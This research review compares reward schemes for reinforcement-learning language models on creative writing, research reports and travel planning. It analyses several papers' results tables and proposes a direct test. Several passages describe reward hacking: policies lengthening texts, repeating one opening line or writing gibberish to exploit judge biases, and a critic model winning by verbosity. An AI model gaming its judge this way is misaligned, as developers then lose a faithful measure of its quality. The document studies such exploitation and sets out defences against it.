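Eight stories from one policy tend to share features. If they all end with the lighthouse keeper waking from a dream, the ending puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others, even if the judge strongly prefers other endings. Likewise, if eight research reports all repeat the same false claim from the same website, the claim puts none of them at a disadvantage.

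A fixed anchor with a better ending would beat these stories more often, but GRPO would still not correct the habit. The ending lowers the reward of all eight stories by about the same amount, and subtracting the group mean cancels that shared loss. Unlike a round robin, the anchor does give the developer a warning, because the policy's win rate stays lower than it would be if the stories ended better.

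Training can correct a habit only while some samples lack it. If each of a policy's samples independently has a 94% chance of showing the habit, 39% of groups of 8 contain at least one sample without it, and this share falls to 8% when the chance is 99%.

### Small preferences that keep growing

Within-group comparison can also keep increasing a trait during training. For example, a judge might add 0.1 to a text's strength for every 100 words, whatever its quality. In a group whose stories average 1,000 words, an equally good story of 1,100 words would then beat an average one 52.5% of the time. Once training had raised the average to 1,100 words, a story of 1,200 words would have the same advantage.

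The table compares this with an anchor that stays at 1,000 words and is otherwise as good as the policy's stories. It shows how many percentage points another 100 words add to a story's chance of winning.

| Policy's average length | Against the fixed anchor | Against an average story in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 words | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 3,000 words | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 4,000 words | 0.4 | 2.5 |

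With a fixed anchor, length grows more slowly because the policy already wins most comparisons. This saturation makes the anchor less useful for learning, but it also limits how strongly the anchor rewards a bad habit. Replacing the anchor with the policy's latest texts would remove this limit. With the within-group reward, length stops growing only when the judge starts to penalize it or the developer intervenes.

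A policy can exploit a judge's biases even when texts compete. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker judge decided whether the solution should win, and the critic gained whatever reward the solver lost. In early experiments, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every prompt by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts.

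### Loss of variety

Neither reward credits a sample for differing from the others. If a judge slightly prefers one kind of lighthouse story, training can lead the policy to write that kind almost every time.

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, published in May 2026, tries to limit both length and loss of variety. It reports training three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to answer questions as a given character. In each random pair, the winner's reward is the length of the group's shortest winner divided by the winner's own length. If a group's winners had 200, 250 and 400 words, their rewards would be 1, 0.8 and 0.5.

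The method then adds a reward for diversity. An embedding model represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, and the program measures how far each answer lies from the average of its subgroup. The most distant answer receives 1, the closest receives 0 and the others receive values in between. If the distances hardly differ, all receive 0. The developer multiplies this reward by a chosen weight, adds it to the pairwise reward and applies the GRPO formula to the answers that did not tie.

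The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model. Judge models scored style and general quality from 0 to 5. The last column gives the average number of clusters of meaning among the answers, so a higher number means more variety.

| Training | Character's style | General quality | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| Pointwise scores | 4.88 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| Pairwise comparison | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
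| Pairwise comparison and diversity reward | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| Pointwise scores and diversity reward | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

Variety fell about as much with pointwise scores as with pairwise comparison, so within-group opponents are not the only cause of the drop. The diversity reward recovered about 30% of the variety lost with pairwise comparison but lowered general quality by 0.2 points. A policy can also exploit the diversity reward. The last model produced more than twice as many clusters as the untrained model but was worse at staying in character than the other trained models. None of the runs used a fixed anchor.

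The length adjustment has the same weakness as other comparisons within a group. It compares each winner with the shortest winner, so if every answer doubles in length, no reward changes. In the paper's example, a question about immoral behaviour, the policy trained with pointwise scores replies in a few short sentences, while the new method's answers are many times longer.

### Stories written for a pairwise judge

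In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained a creative writing policy against a pairwise judge for hundreds of steps. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and online DPO made the winner more likely. This is within-group comparison with groups of two.

Raychev and colleagues evaluated the policies with a separate 32-billion-parameter model. They had trained it to predict which of two human-written Reddit stories received more votes, and it was right on 79% of new pairs. They then trained the judges on its predictions.

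Even so, a policy can exploit the judge when its opponents improve along with it. In a run where the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters and the judge reasoned before its verdict, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 at step 320 to 1,972 at step 460, while the evaluator's fell from 803 to 502. Both are Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings determines the expected win rate. The judge would therefore pick the later policy's story over the earlier one's 72% of the time, and the evaluator only 15% of the time.

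In seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first reached a higher peak score from the evaluator than policies trained with reasoning judges. They also lost less between the peak and the end of training, an average of 60 points compared with 130. The two kinds of judge were themselves trained by different methods, so the reasoning may not explain the difference.

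Stories could earn a high rating even when most of them opened identically. At the peak of the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a non-reasoning judge of the same size, 94% of the stories began with the same line. An evaluator that reads two stories for one prompt can't detect that stories for other prompts begin the same way. Raychev and colleagues did not have people rate the stories or train against fixed anchors, so their results can't show which reward is easier to exploit.

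### Which defences work?

A limit on length is the simplest defence. Kenton and colleagues stopped the critic from dominating by penalising critiques above a limit of at most 150 words, but this kept the critic from making some arguments clearly. A similar cap could remove useful evidence from a research report. It suits stories better, since a prompt can specify their length. Developers can also correct for length in evaluations, which makes the measurement fairer but doesn't change the policy's incentive. According to *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), Arena-Hard reports win rates that control for style, including verbosity and formatting.

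Separate checks work well for requirements that a program or model can verify. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first trained a 32-billion-parameter model with only a pointwise reward for writing quality. The model's answers grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens, and its score on IFEval, a test of verifiable instructions such as word counts, fell from 83.36% to 80.41%. They then had a second model check each sample against the prompt's constraints, and lowered the reward of any sample that violated them to below the group mean.

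The same adjustment could follow a round robin. If four stories have win rates of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0 and the best one breaks the word limit, a penalty of 0.8 lowers its reward to 0.2. That is below the new mean of 0.3, so training makes that story less likely. With this method, the model's IFEval score rose to 86.65% and its WritingBench score rose from 6.14 to 7.93. In human comparisons on 200 tasks, it won 45.5% of the time against the model trained only for writing quality, with ties counted separately.

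*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates the check from the judge in another way. For coding agents, the judge compares only samples with the same verified outcome, and the method limits the resulting rewards so that a failed attempt can't score higher than a successful one. A developer could similarly check the citations in research reports and let the judge compare only the reports that pass. But if all eight reports in a group contain the same false claim, a factual penalty also cancels out under GRPO. Liao and colleagues drop groups in which every sample fails the check, which avoids training on them but doesn't teach the policy how to pass.

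A second judge is most useful for detecting exploitation if its verdicts are not used in the reward. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes this approach for agents that operate computers. With one reward model, the share of attempts it accepted rose by 30.1 percentage points during training, while the share that passed a rule-based check rose by only 5.1. Writing has no such rule-based check, and a second judge may share the first one's faults, as WritingBench's high score for unreadable texts suggests. Raychev and colleagues had another Qwen3 model compare stories from policies trained by judges with and without reasoning. It preferred those from the judges without reasoning in 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm the evaluator's ranking. A judge from a different model family would be a more independent check.

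People can detect obvious failures by reading a small sample. If 10% of a policy's texts contain a strange habit, 30 random texts have a 96% chance of including at least one example. Reading texts for many prompts together helps, because a repeated opening line looks normal in a single story. Detecting small differences in quality requires far more reading, since even 166 human comparisons left Jia and colleagues with an uncertain result.

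## Which reward has produced better writers and research agents?

ArenaRL has the closest test of one shared opponent against many. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with each of five tournament formats, but for travel planning instead of writing. The shared opponent was a moving anchor that the current policy wrote by greedy decoding, so the experiment doesn't cover fixed texts from outside, such as the anchors in Writing-RL.

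### Five formats on travel planning

The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, first learned from 2,600 example solutions and then trained by reinforcement learning with groups of 8. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 250 requests, 50 for each of five tasks: multi-stop routes, searches for nearby places, transport comparisons, one-day trips and multi-day trips. Two judges compared each answer with a baseline prepared by a strong closed-source model. The scores are the percentage of these comparisons that the policy won, excluding ties.

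| Format | Comparisons per group | Nearby places | Average of the other four tasks | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 29.7 | 13.1 | 16.4 |
| Greedy anchor | 7 | 41.3 | 24.4 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 43.0 | 24.6 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 52.4 | 24.6 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 69.9 | 23.2 | 32.5 |
| Round robin | 28 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 32.9 |

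Every format greatly improved the policy. Judging by the overall mean, more comparisons helped, but seeded elimination did almost as well as the round robin while using half as many.

However, nearly all the difference between the formats comes from the searches for nearby places. On the other four tasks, the greedy anchor scored 24.4 and the round robin 24.5. With 50 test requests, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the choice of requests alone probably doesn't explain the 25-point gap on nearby places. But Zhang and colleagues report only one result per format, and two training runs with the same format might also score differently.

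Group size mattered more than the format. With seeded elimination, the mean was 20.8 for groups of 2, 32.5 for groups of 8 and 41.8 for groups of 16. Doubling the group from 8 to 16 added 9.3 points, while replacing the greedy anchor with a round robin added 5.1. A greedy anchor needs only 15 comparisons for 16 samples, about half as many as a round robin needs for 8, so a developer could use a greedy anchor with larger groups instead. But the policy would have to write twice as many samples, which takes a lot of compute for agents that search and use tools.

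In another run, Zhang and colleagues skipped the example solutions and started directly with reinforcement learning. On searches for nearby places, the policy at first scored 0 against the baseline answers but reached 71% by step 160. If those baselines had been the anchors for a win-or-loss reward, almost every early sample would have lost, leaving the policy little to learn from. Comparison within the group could still rank the failed attempts.

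### ArenaRL against pointwise scores

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared seeded elimination with GRPO and GSPO, which both used pointwise scores. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that adjusts the probability of a whole output instead of each token.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO, pointwise | GSPO, pointwise | ArenaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, win rate | 16.4 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 41.8 |
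| Research reports, win rate | 16.7 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 64.3 |
| Research reports, valid outputs | 32% | 17% | 21% | 99% |
| Writing, mean score out of 100 | 72.17 | 73.60 | 73.03 | 80.30 |

The win rates for research reports count only tasks on which the agent produced a valid answer. Many agents filled their context (the amount of text they can process at once) before they finished. The agent trained with pointwise GRPO completed only 17 of the 100 test tasks, so its 25.2% win rate is based on very few reports. If missing reports counted as losses, its win rate would be about 4% and ArenaRL's about 64%.

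The pointwise judge scored each sample separately and read only the final answer, whereas ArenaRL's judge compared samples and also read the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Either difference, or both, might explain why the agent learned to finish its reports.

The writing mean covers six domains of WritingBench, three parts of HelloBench (another test of long texts), and LongBench-Write. ArenaRL's largest gain over the model before reinforcement learning was in literature and art, from 63.72 to 75.02. On open-ended questions, it gained less than a point and finished slightly behind GSPO. These benchmarks score texts rather than running a tournament, so the result doesn't depend on testing the policy in its training format. However, WritingBench gave a high score to the unreadable texts from Writing-Zero's pointwise run.

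Human evaluators agreed with the judges in 73.9% of cases on travel planning and research reports. This level of agreement supports the large gaps in the table better than it supports the small differences between tournament formats.

### Tournament rewards on research reports

Yang and colleagues kept the policy, prompts, tools and judge the same and changed how they turned the judge's feedback into a reward. This makes their study more informative about reward design than ArenaRL's main comparison, although neither comparison includes a fixed anchor in training. They evaluated the trained agents on Du and colleagues' benchmark, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.13 before training.

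The best tournament setting scored 52.28 after one pass through the training data, compared with 46.25 for the round robin and 42.79 for the best pointwise method. After two passes, another tournament setting scored 55.09, compared with 50.57 for the round robin and 50.71 for the best pointwise method.

GDPO, the pointwise method that scored 50.71, has the judge rate each criterion in a separate call. With 5 to 7 criteria per prompt and 8 samples, this takes 40 to 56 calls, compared with 28 for the round robin. Pointwise scoring could therefore match a round robin here, but with more judge calls.

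Yang and colleagues compared the best of ten tournament settings with a single round-robin run, a comparison that favours the tournaments. After two passes, the ten settings averaged 51.8, only 1.2 points above the round robin, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Six of the ten beat the round robin. A fairer test would choose the setting on one set of tasks, repeat the training several times, and test the resulting models on another set. That would take a lot of compute, since a single run took about 1,700 to 3,650 GPU hours.

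Further training did not settle the differences. At step 1,600, after a third pass, training with eight tournaments between pairs gave a score of 55.34, compared with 51.91 for one tournament. Four tournaments gave 54.46, slightly below their 55.04 at step 1,100.

### Running times

The next table gives the time the first pass takes. The pointwise figures are averages over five methods, and the tournaments are pairwise.

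| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 11.48 | 38.98 |
| Round robin | 28 | 88.59 | 46.25 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.65 | 42.40 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.91 | 51.01 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.77 | 52.28 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.05 | 46.33 |

Yang and colleagues give 8 calls for pointwise scoring, which is correct only for the methods that assign one overall score.

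Three tournaments took 23.5% less time than the round robin and scored 6 points higher. Four tournaments used 28 calls, as many as the round robin, and scored almost the same, so the first-pass results don't show that tournaments use them better. After the second pass, however, four tournaments led by 4.5 points.

The number of calls explains only part of the running time. Each additional tournament added 3 to 5 hours, but training with a single tournament took 48 hours longer than the pointwise average. Some of the remaining time may come from the agents, for instance if training on comparisons led them to search more or write longer reports. The published times do not separate the agent's work from the judge's.

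### Changing the judge or the task

The main scores come from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that judged the samples during training, so a policy that had learned this judge's particular preferences could receive inflated scores. To check for this, Yang and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model evaluate the agents from the end of the first pass.

| Reward | Original judge | Qwen3 judge |
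|---|---|---|
| GRPO, separate score for each criterion | 42.79 | 24.22 |
| GDPO | 40.61 | 33.53 |
| Round robin | 46.25 | 35.50 |
| One tournament | 42.40 | 38.64 |
| Two tournaments | 51.01 | 42.02 |
| Three tournaments | 52.28 | 38.71 |
| Four tournaments | 46.33 | 43.06 |

The tournaments still did best, so their lead can't come entirely from fitting the original judge. But GRPO with separate criterion scores fell from the best pointwise method to the worst, and a single tournament moved from below the round robin to above it. Three repeated evaluations with the Qwen3 judge gave standard deviations of at most 0.10 points, so this judge was consistent, but repeating the evaluation doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

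On HealthBench-Professional, a test of medical answers, the differences were much smaller. The model scored 47.26 before training, 50.55 after training with the best pointwise method and 51.69 with the round robin. With one to four tournaments, it scored between 51.05 and 52.54.

The tournament also beat two pointwise methods when Yang and colleagues changed the policy or the training judge. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the best tournament setting scored 48.94 after two passes, compared with 41.67 for the better pointwise method. With the larger policy and the Qwen3 model as the training judge, the scores were 55.75 and 47.65. Neither experiment included a round robin or GDPO, the strongest competitors in the main comparison.

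### Writing against one random sample

Writing-Zero tests within-group comparison on texts closer to ordinary creative writing. Jia and colleagues trained policies from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and from a version already trained on example answers. BRPO's rewards came from comparisons with one random sample from the same group, and the pointwise rewards from a separate reward model.

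| Starting model and reward | WritingBench, out of 10 | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, pointwise | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model, BRPO | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Base model, BRPO with two votes | 8.35 | 3.86 |
| Model taught by examples, no reinforcement learning | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Model taught by examples, pointwise | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Model taught by examples, BRPO | 8.68 | 3.93 |

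For both starting points, the pointwise policy ranks higher on WritingBench and the BRPO policy ranks higher on the in-house test. The in-house test is probably more reliable for the first pair, because the pointwise policy had begun to write gibberish. It is less clear which test is more reliable for the second pair.

On 166 prompts, human evaluators compared the BRPO policy with the model trained only on examples. They preferred BRPO on 47 prompts, preferred the other model on 13, and rated the two equal on the rest. This is good evidence that BRPO improved the writing. The evaluators also preferred BRPO to pointwise training, but by too small a margin to establish which reward was better.

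BRPO did no worse in human evaluation, even though its judge was less accurate than the pointwise reward model on pairs of Chinese texts. Accuracy on prepared pairs may not predict how useful a judge is in training, where the samples differ less and the policy can exploit the judge's faults. Taking two votes per comparison doubled the judge calls and raised the two scores by only 0.06 and 0.02.

### A different opponent for every sample

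*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses random opponents, but draws a separate one for each sample. In a group of 6, the judge compares each sample with one of the other five, and the sample receives 2 if the judge selects it and −2 otherwise. This takes 6 comparisons and prevents a single extreme text from deciding every reward in the group.

The policy also had to choose whether to plan before writing. It was supposed to plan a long text first but write a short one, such as a greeting or slogan, directly. The judge never saw the plan, but a rule subtracted 5 from the reward if the policy chose wrongly. Another rule subtracted up to 5 if a long text was too short or a short text too long. GRPO then turned the total rewards into advantages.

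These penalties can outweigh the result of the comparison. A sample that wins but wrongly includes a plan gets −3, while one that loses but has no plan gets −2, so training favours the worse text.

The results below use WritingBench for long texts and a set of Chinese greetings for short ones. The greeting score is the percentage of greetings rated excellent.

| Policy size | WritingBench before | WritingBench after | Greetings before | Greetings after |
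|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 63.06 | 73.65 | 64.2% | 90.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 71.35 | 77.36 | 74.0% | 91.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | 77.11 | 82.42 | 68.0% | 93.6% |

Wei and colleagues attribute much of the improvement on greetings to skipping the plan. Better choices about when to plan can't explain all the gains, however. The smallest model gained the most on WritingBench, but its accuracy on a separate test of whether a prompt needed a plan fell from 64.7% to 56.8%.

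The judge, another Qwen3 model, was trained on about 43,000 preference pairs for stories and 6,000 for greetings. It agreed with the recorded preferences on 80.7% of story pairs, far more often than Jia and colleagues' judge did on Chinese creative writing, though the test pairs were different. The policies were therefore trained with a specialised judge as well as random opponents. Wei and colleagues compared them only with the models before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the gains whether a fixed anchor or pointwise score would have worked as well.

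### One opponent against fifteen

*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends ArenaRL and compares it with several earlier rewards, including BRPO and Pref-GRPO, a round-robin reward that other researchers developed for image generation. All the methods used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and the same judge model, and the scores are again win rates against fixed baseline answers.

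| Method | Opponents within the group | Travel planning | Research reports | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, pointwise | None | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17% |
| BRPO | One random sample | 25.8 | 40.1 | 88% |
| Pref-GRPO | Every other sample | 32.2 | 47.3 | 96% |
| ArenaRL | Seeded elimination | 35.9 | 54.7 | 99% |
| ArenaFlow | Seeded elimination, with additions | 55.4 | 69.1 | 99% |

The first three rows are the most useful because those policies all learned from examples before reinforcement learning and their judges read only final answers. Comparing with one random sample added 9.4 points on travel planning over pointwise scoring, and comparing with every sample added another 6.4. BRPO also raised the share of valid reports from 17% to 88%. ArenaRL's high rate of valid reports therefore doesn't seem to require a judge that reads the agent's reasoning.

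BRPO and Pref-GRPO use different numbers of opponents, and BRPO also skips GRPO's normalization and discards lopsided groups. The 6.4-point gain therefore reflects all three differences combined, and it came with eight times as many comparisons.

ArenaRL's row is harder to compare with the others because here it had no training on examples and its judge read the reasoning as well as the answer. In the original ArenaRL paper, a version trained on examples scored 41.8 on travel planning and 64.3 on research reports. The scores here, without that training, are 6 to 10 points lower, a difference as large as many of the gaps between rewards. The scores for pointwise GRPO match those in the earlier paper to the last decimal, so the researchers may have reused them instead of training that baseline again.

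Pref-GRPO's 32.2 is also well below the original ArenaRL's 41.8, although both used groups of 16 and training examples. In the earlier test of formats, a round robin was slightly better than seeded elimination. This reversal may come from the judge's access to the reasoning or other differences between the two implementations rather than the tournament format.

### Credit for steps and a memory of strategies

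ArenaFlow changes how the policy uses a tournament's results. When a sample wins a match, the judge also marks the steps that contributed most to the win. If A is the sample's advantage and g is the importance of a step on a scale from 0 to 1, the step's own advantage is

A(step) = A + max(A, 0) · g

In a sample with an advantage of 1.5, a step with g = 1 receives 3.0 and a step with g = 0 receives 1.5. If the sample's advantage is negative, g has no effect. Steps that the judge marks in later rounds count for more, because the sample has beaten stronger opponents by then.

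The judge also writes short descriptions of strategies from the matches. A program stores them, retrieves three for each new prompt and stops using those that have repeatedly failed to help. ArenaFlow's travel score fell from 55.4 to 41.2 without this memory, and to 48.6 without the extra credit for steps. Most of its lead over ArenaRL therefore comes from these additions rather than from the choice of opponent.

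Zhang and colleagues report that pointwise GRPO needed 128 judge calls and 57 minutes, ArenaRL 240 and 76, ArenaFlow 248 and 82, and Pref-GRPO 960 and 122. These call counts match one training step with eight groups of 16, so the times probably refer to one step too. Pref-GRPO's round robin used four times as many calls as ArenaRL but took only 60% longer.

They also tested the research agents on Du and colleagues' benchmark, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge because it hadn't judged during training. Pointwise GRPO scored 28.6, Pref-GRPO 34.1, ArenaRL 37.6 and ArenaFlow 43.2. This order matches the other research results, which makes it less likely that the training judge's preferences caused the gains. These scores can't be compared with Tournament-GRPO's 55.09, because a different model graded those reports.

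### What would a direct test look like?

A direct test would train one policy against fixed outside texts and another against its own samples, with the same prompts, judge, algorithm and number of judge calls. It would also need several training runs for each reward and human readers to judge the final outputs. ArenaRL, Tournament-GRPO, Writing-Zero, UniCreative and ArenaFlow do not include the run against fixed outside texts.

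*RankBuffer* (2026) describes two more closely matched rewards from RRC, the method of Wang and colleagues. RRC-AGR counts wins against reference responses, and RRC-SCR counts wins among samples from the same group. Comparing them with equal numbers of judge calls would come close to isolating the effect of the choice of opponent. The comparison would still need to include stories or research reports as well as chat answers, because text length affects both the judge's decisions and the computation required.

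Munos and colleagues varied the opponent in their summarisation experiment, but their fixed opponent was a weak model, so the result may not apply to a strong, carefully chosen anchor.

Evidence for outside anchors in long writing comes mainly from Writing-RL, which gained 2.3 to 3.3 points with anchors that changed during training. These gains aren't comparable to ArenaRL's 8.1-point gain on writing because the starting models, training prompts and benchmarks differ.

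Several policies trained with within-group rewards were nevertheless tested against fixed baselines at the end. ArenaRL and ArenaFlow measured win rates against prepared answers, and Tournament-GRPO used a benchmark with a reference report for each task. Improvement on these tests means that the policies didn't just learn to beat their own latest versions. A policy trained with the same baseline texts as anchors would have an unfair advantage, so a direct comparison of the two rewards should use different texts for training and evaluation.

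| Study | What differed between the runs | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ArenaRL formats | Tournament format and number of comparisons | How a moving anchor compares with fuller rankings on travel planning |
| Zhang and colleagues, ArenaRL main results | Pointwise or tournament reward, and what the judge read | Whether the whole method beats pointwise scoring |
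| Yang and colleagues, Tournament-GRPO | How the judge's feedback became a reward | How pointwise, round-robin and tournament rewards compare on research reports |
| Jia and colleagues, Writing-Zero | Type of judge and training algorithm | Whether the combination of pairwise judge and BRPO improves writing |
| Wei and colleagues, UniCreative | Before or after reinforcement learning | Whether random opponents work together with rules for planning and length |
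| Zhang and colleagues, ArenaFlow | Opponents, algorithm, preparation and use of the judge's comments | Whether one or many opponents beat pointwise scores, and how much the additions help |
| Lei and colleagues, Writing-RL | Pointwise or anchor reward, and choice of anchors | Whether comparison with outside texts improves long writing |
| Munos and colleagues, summarisation | Fixed, current or mixed opponent | How the opponent affects short summaries when the fixed one is weak |
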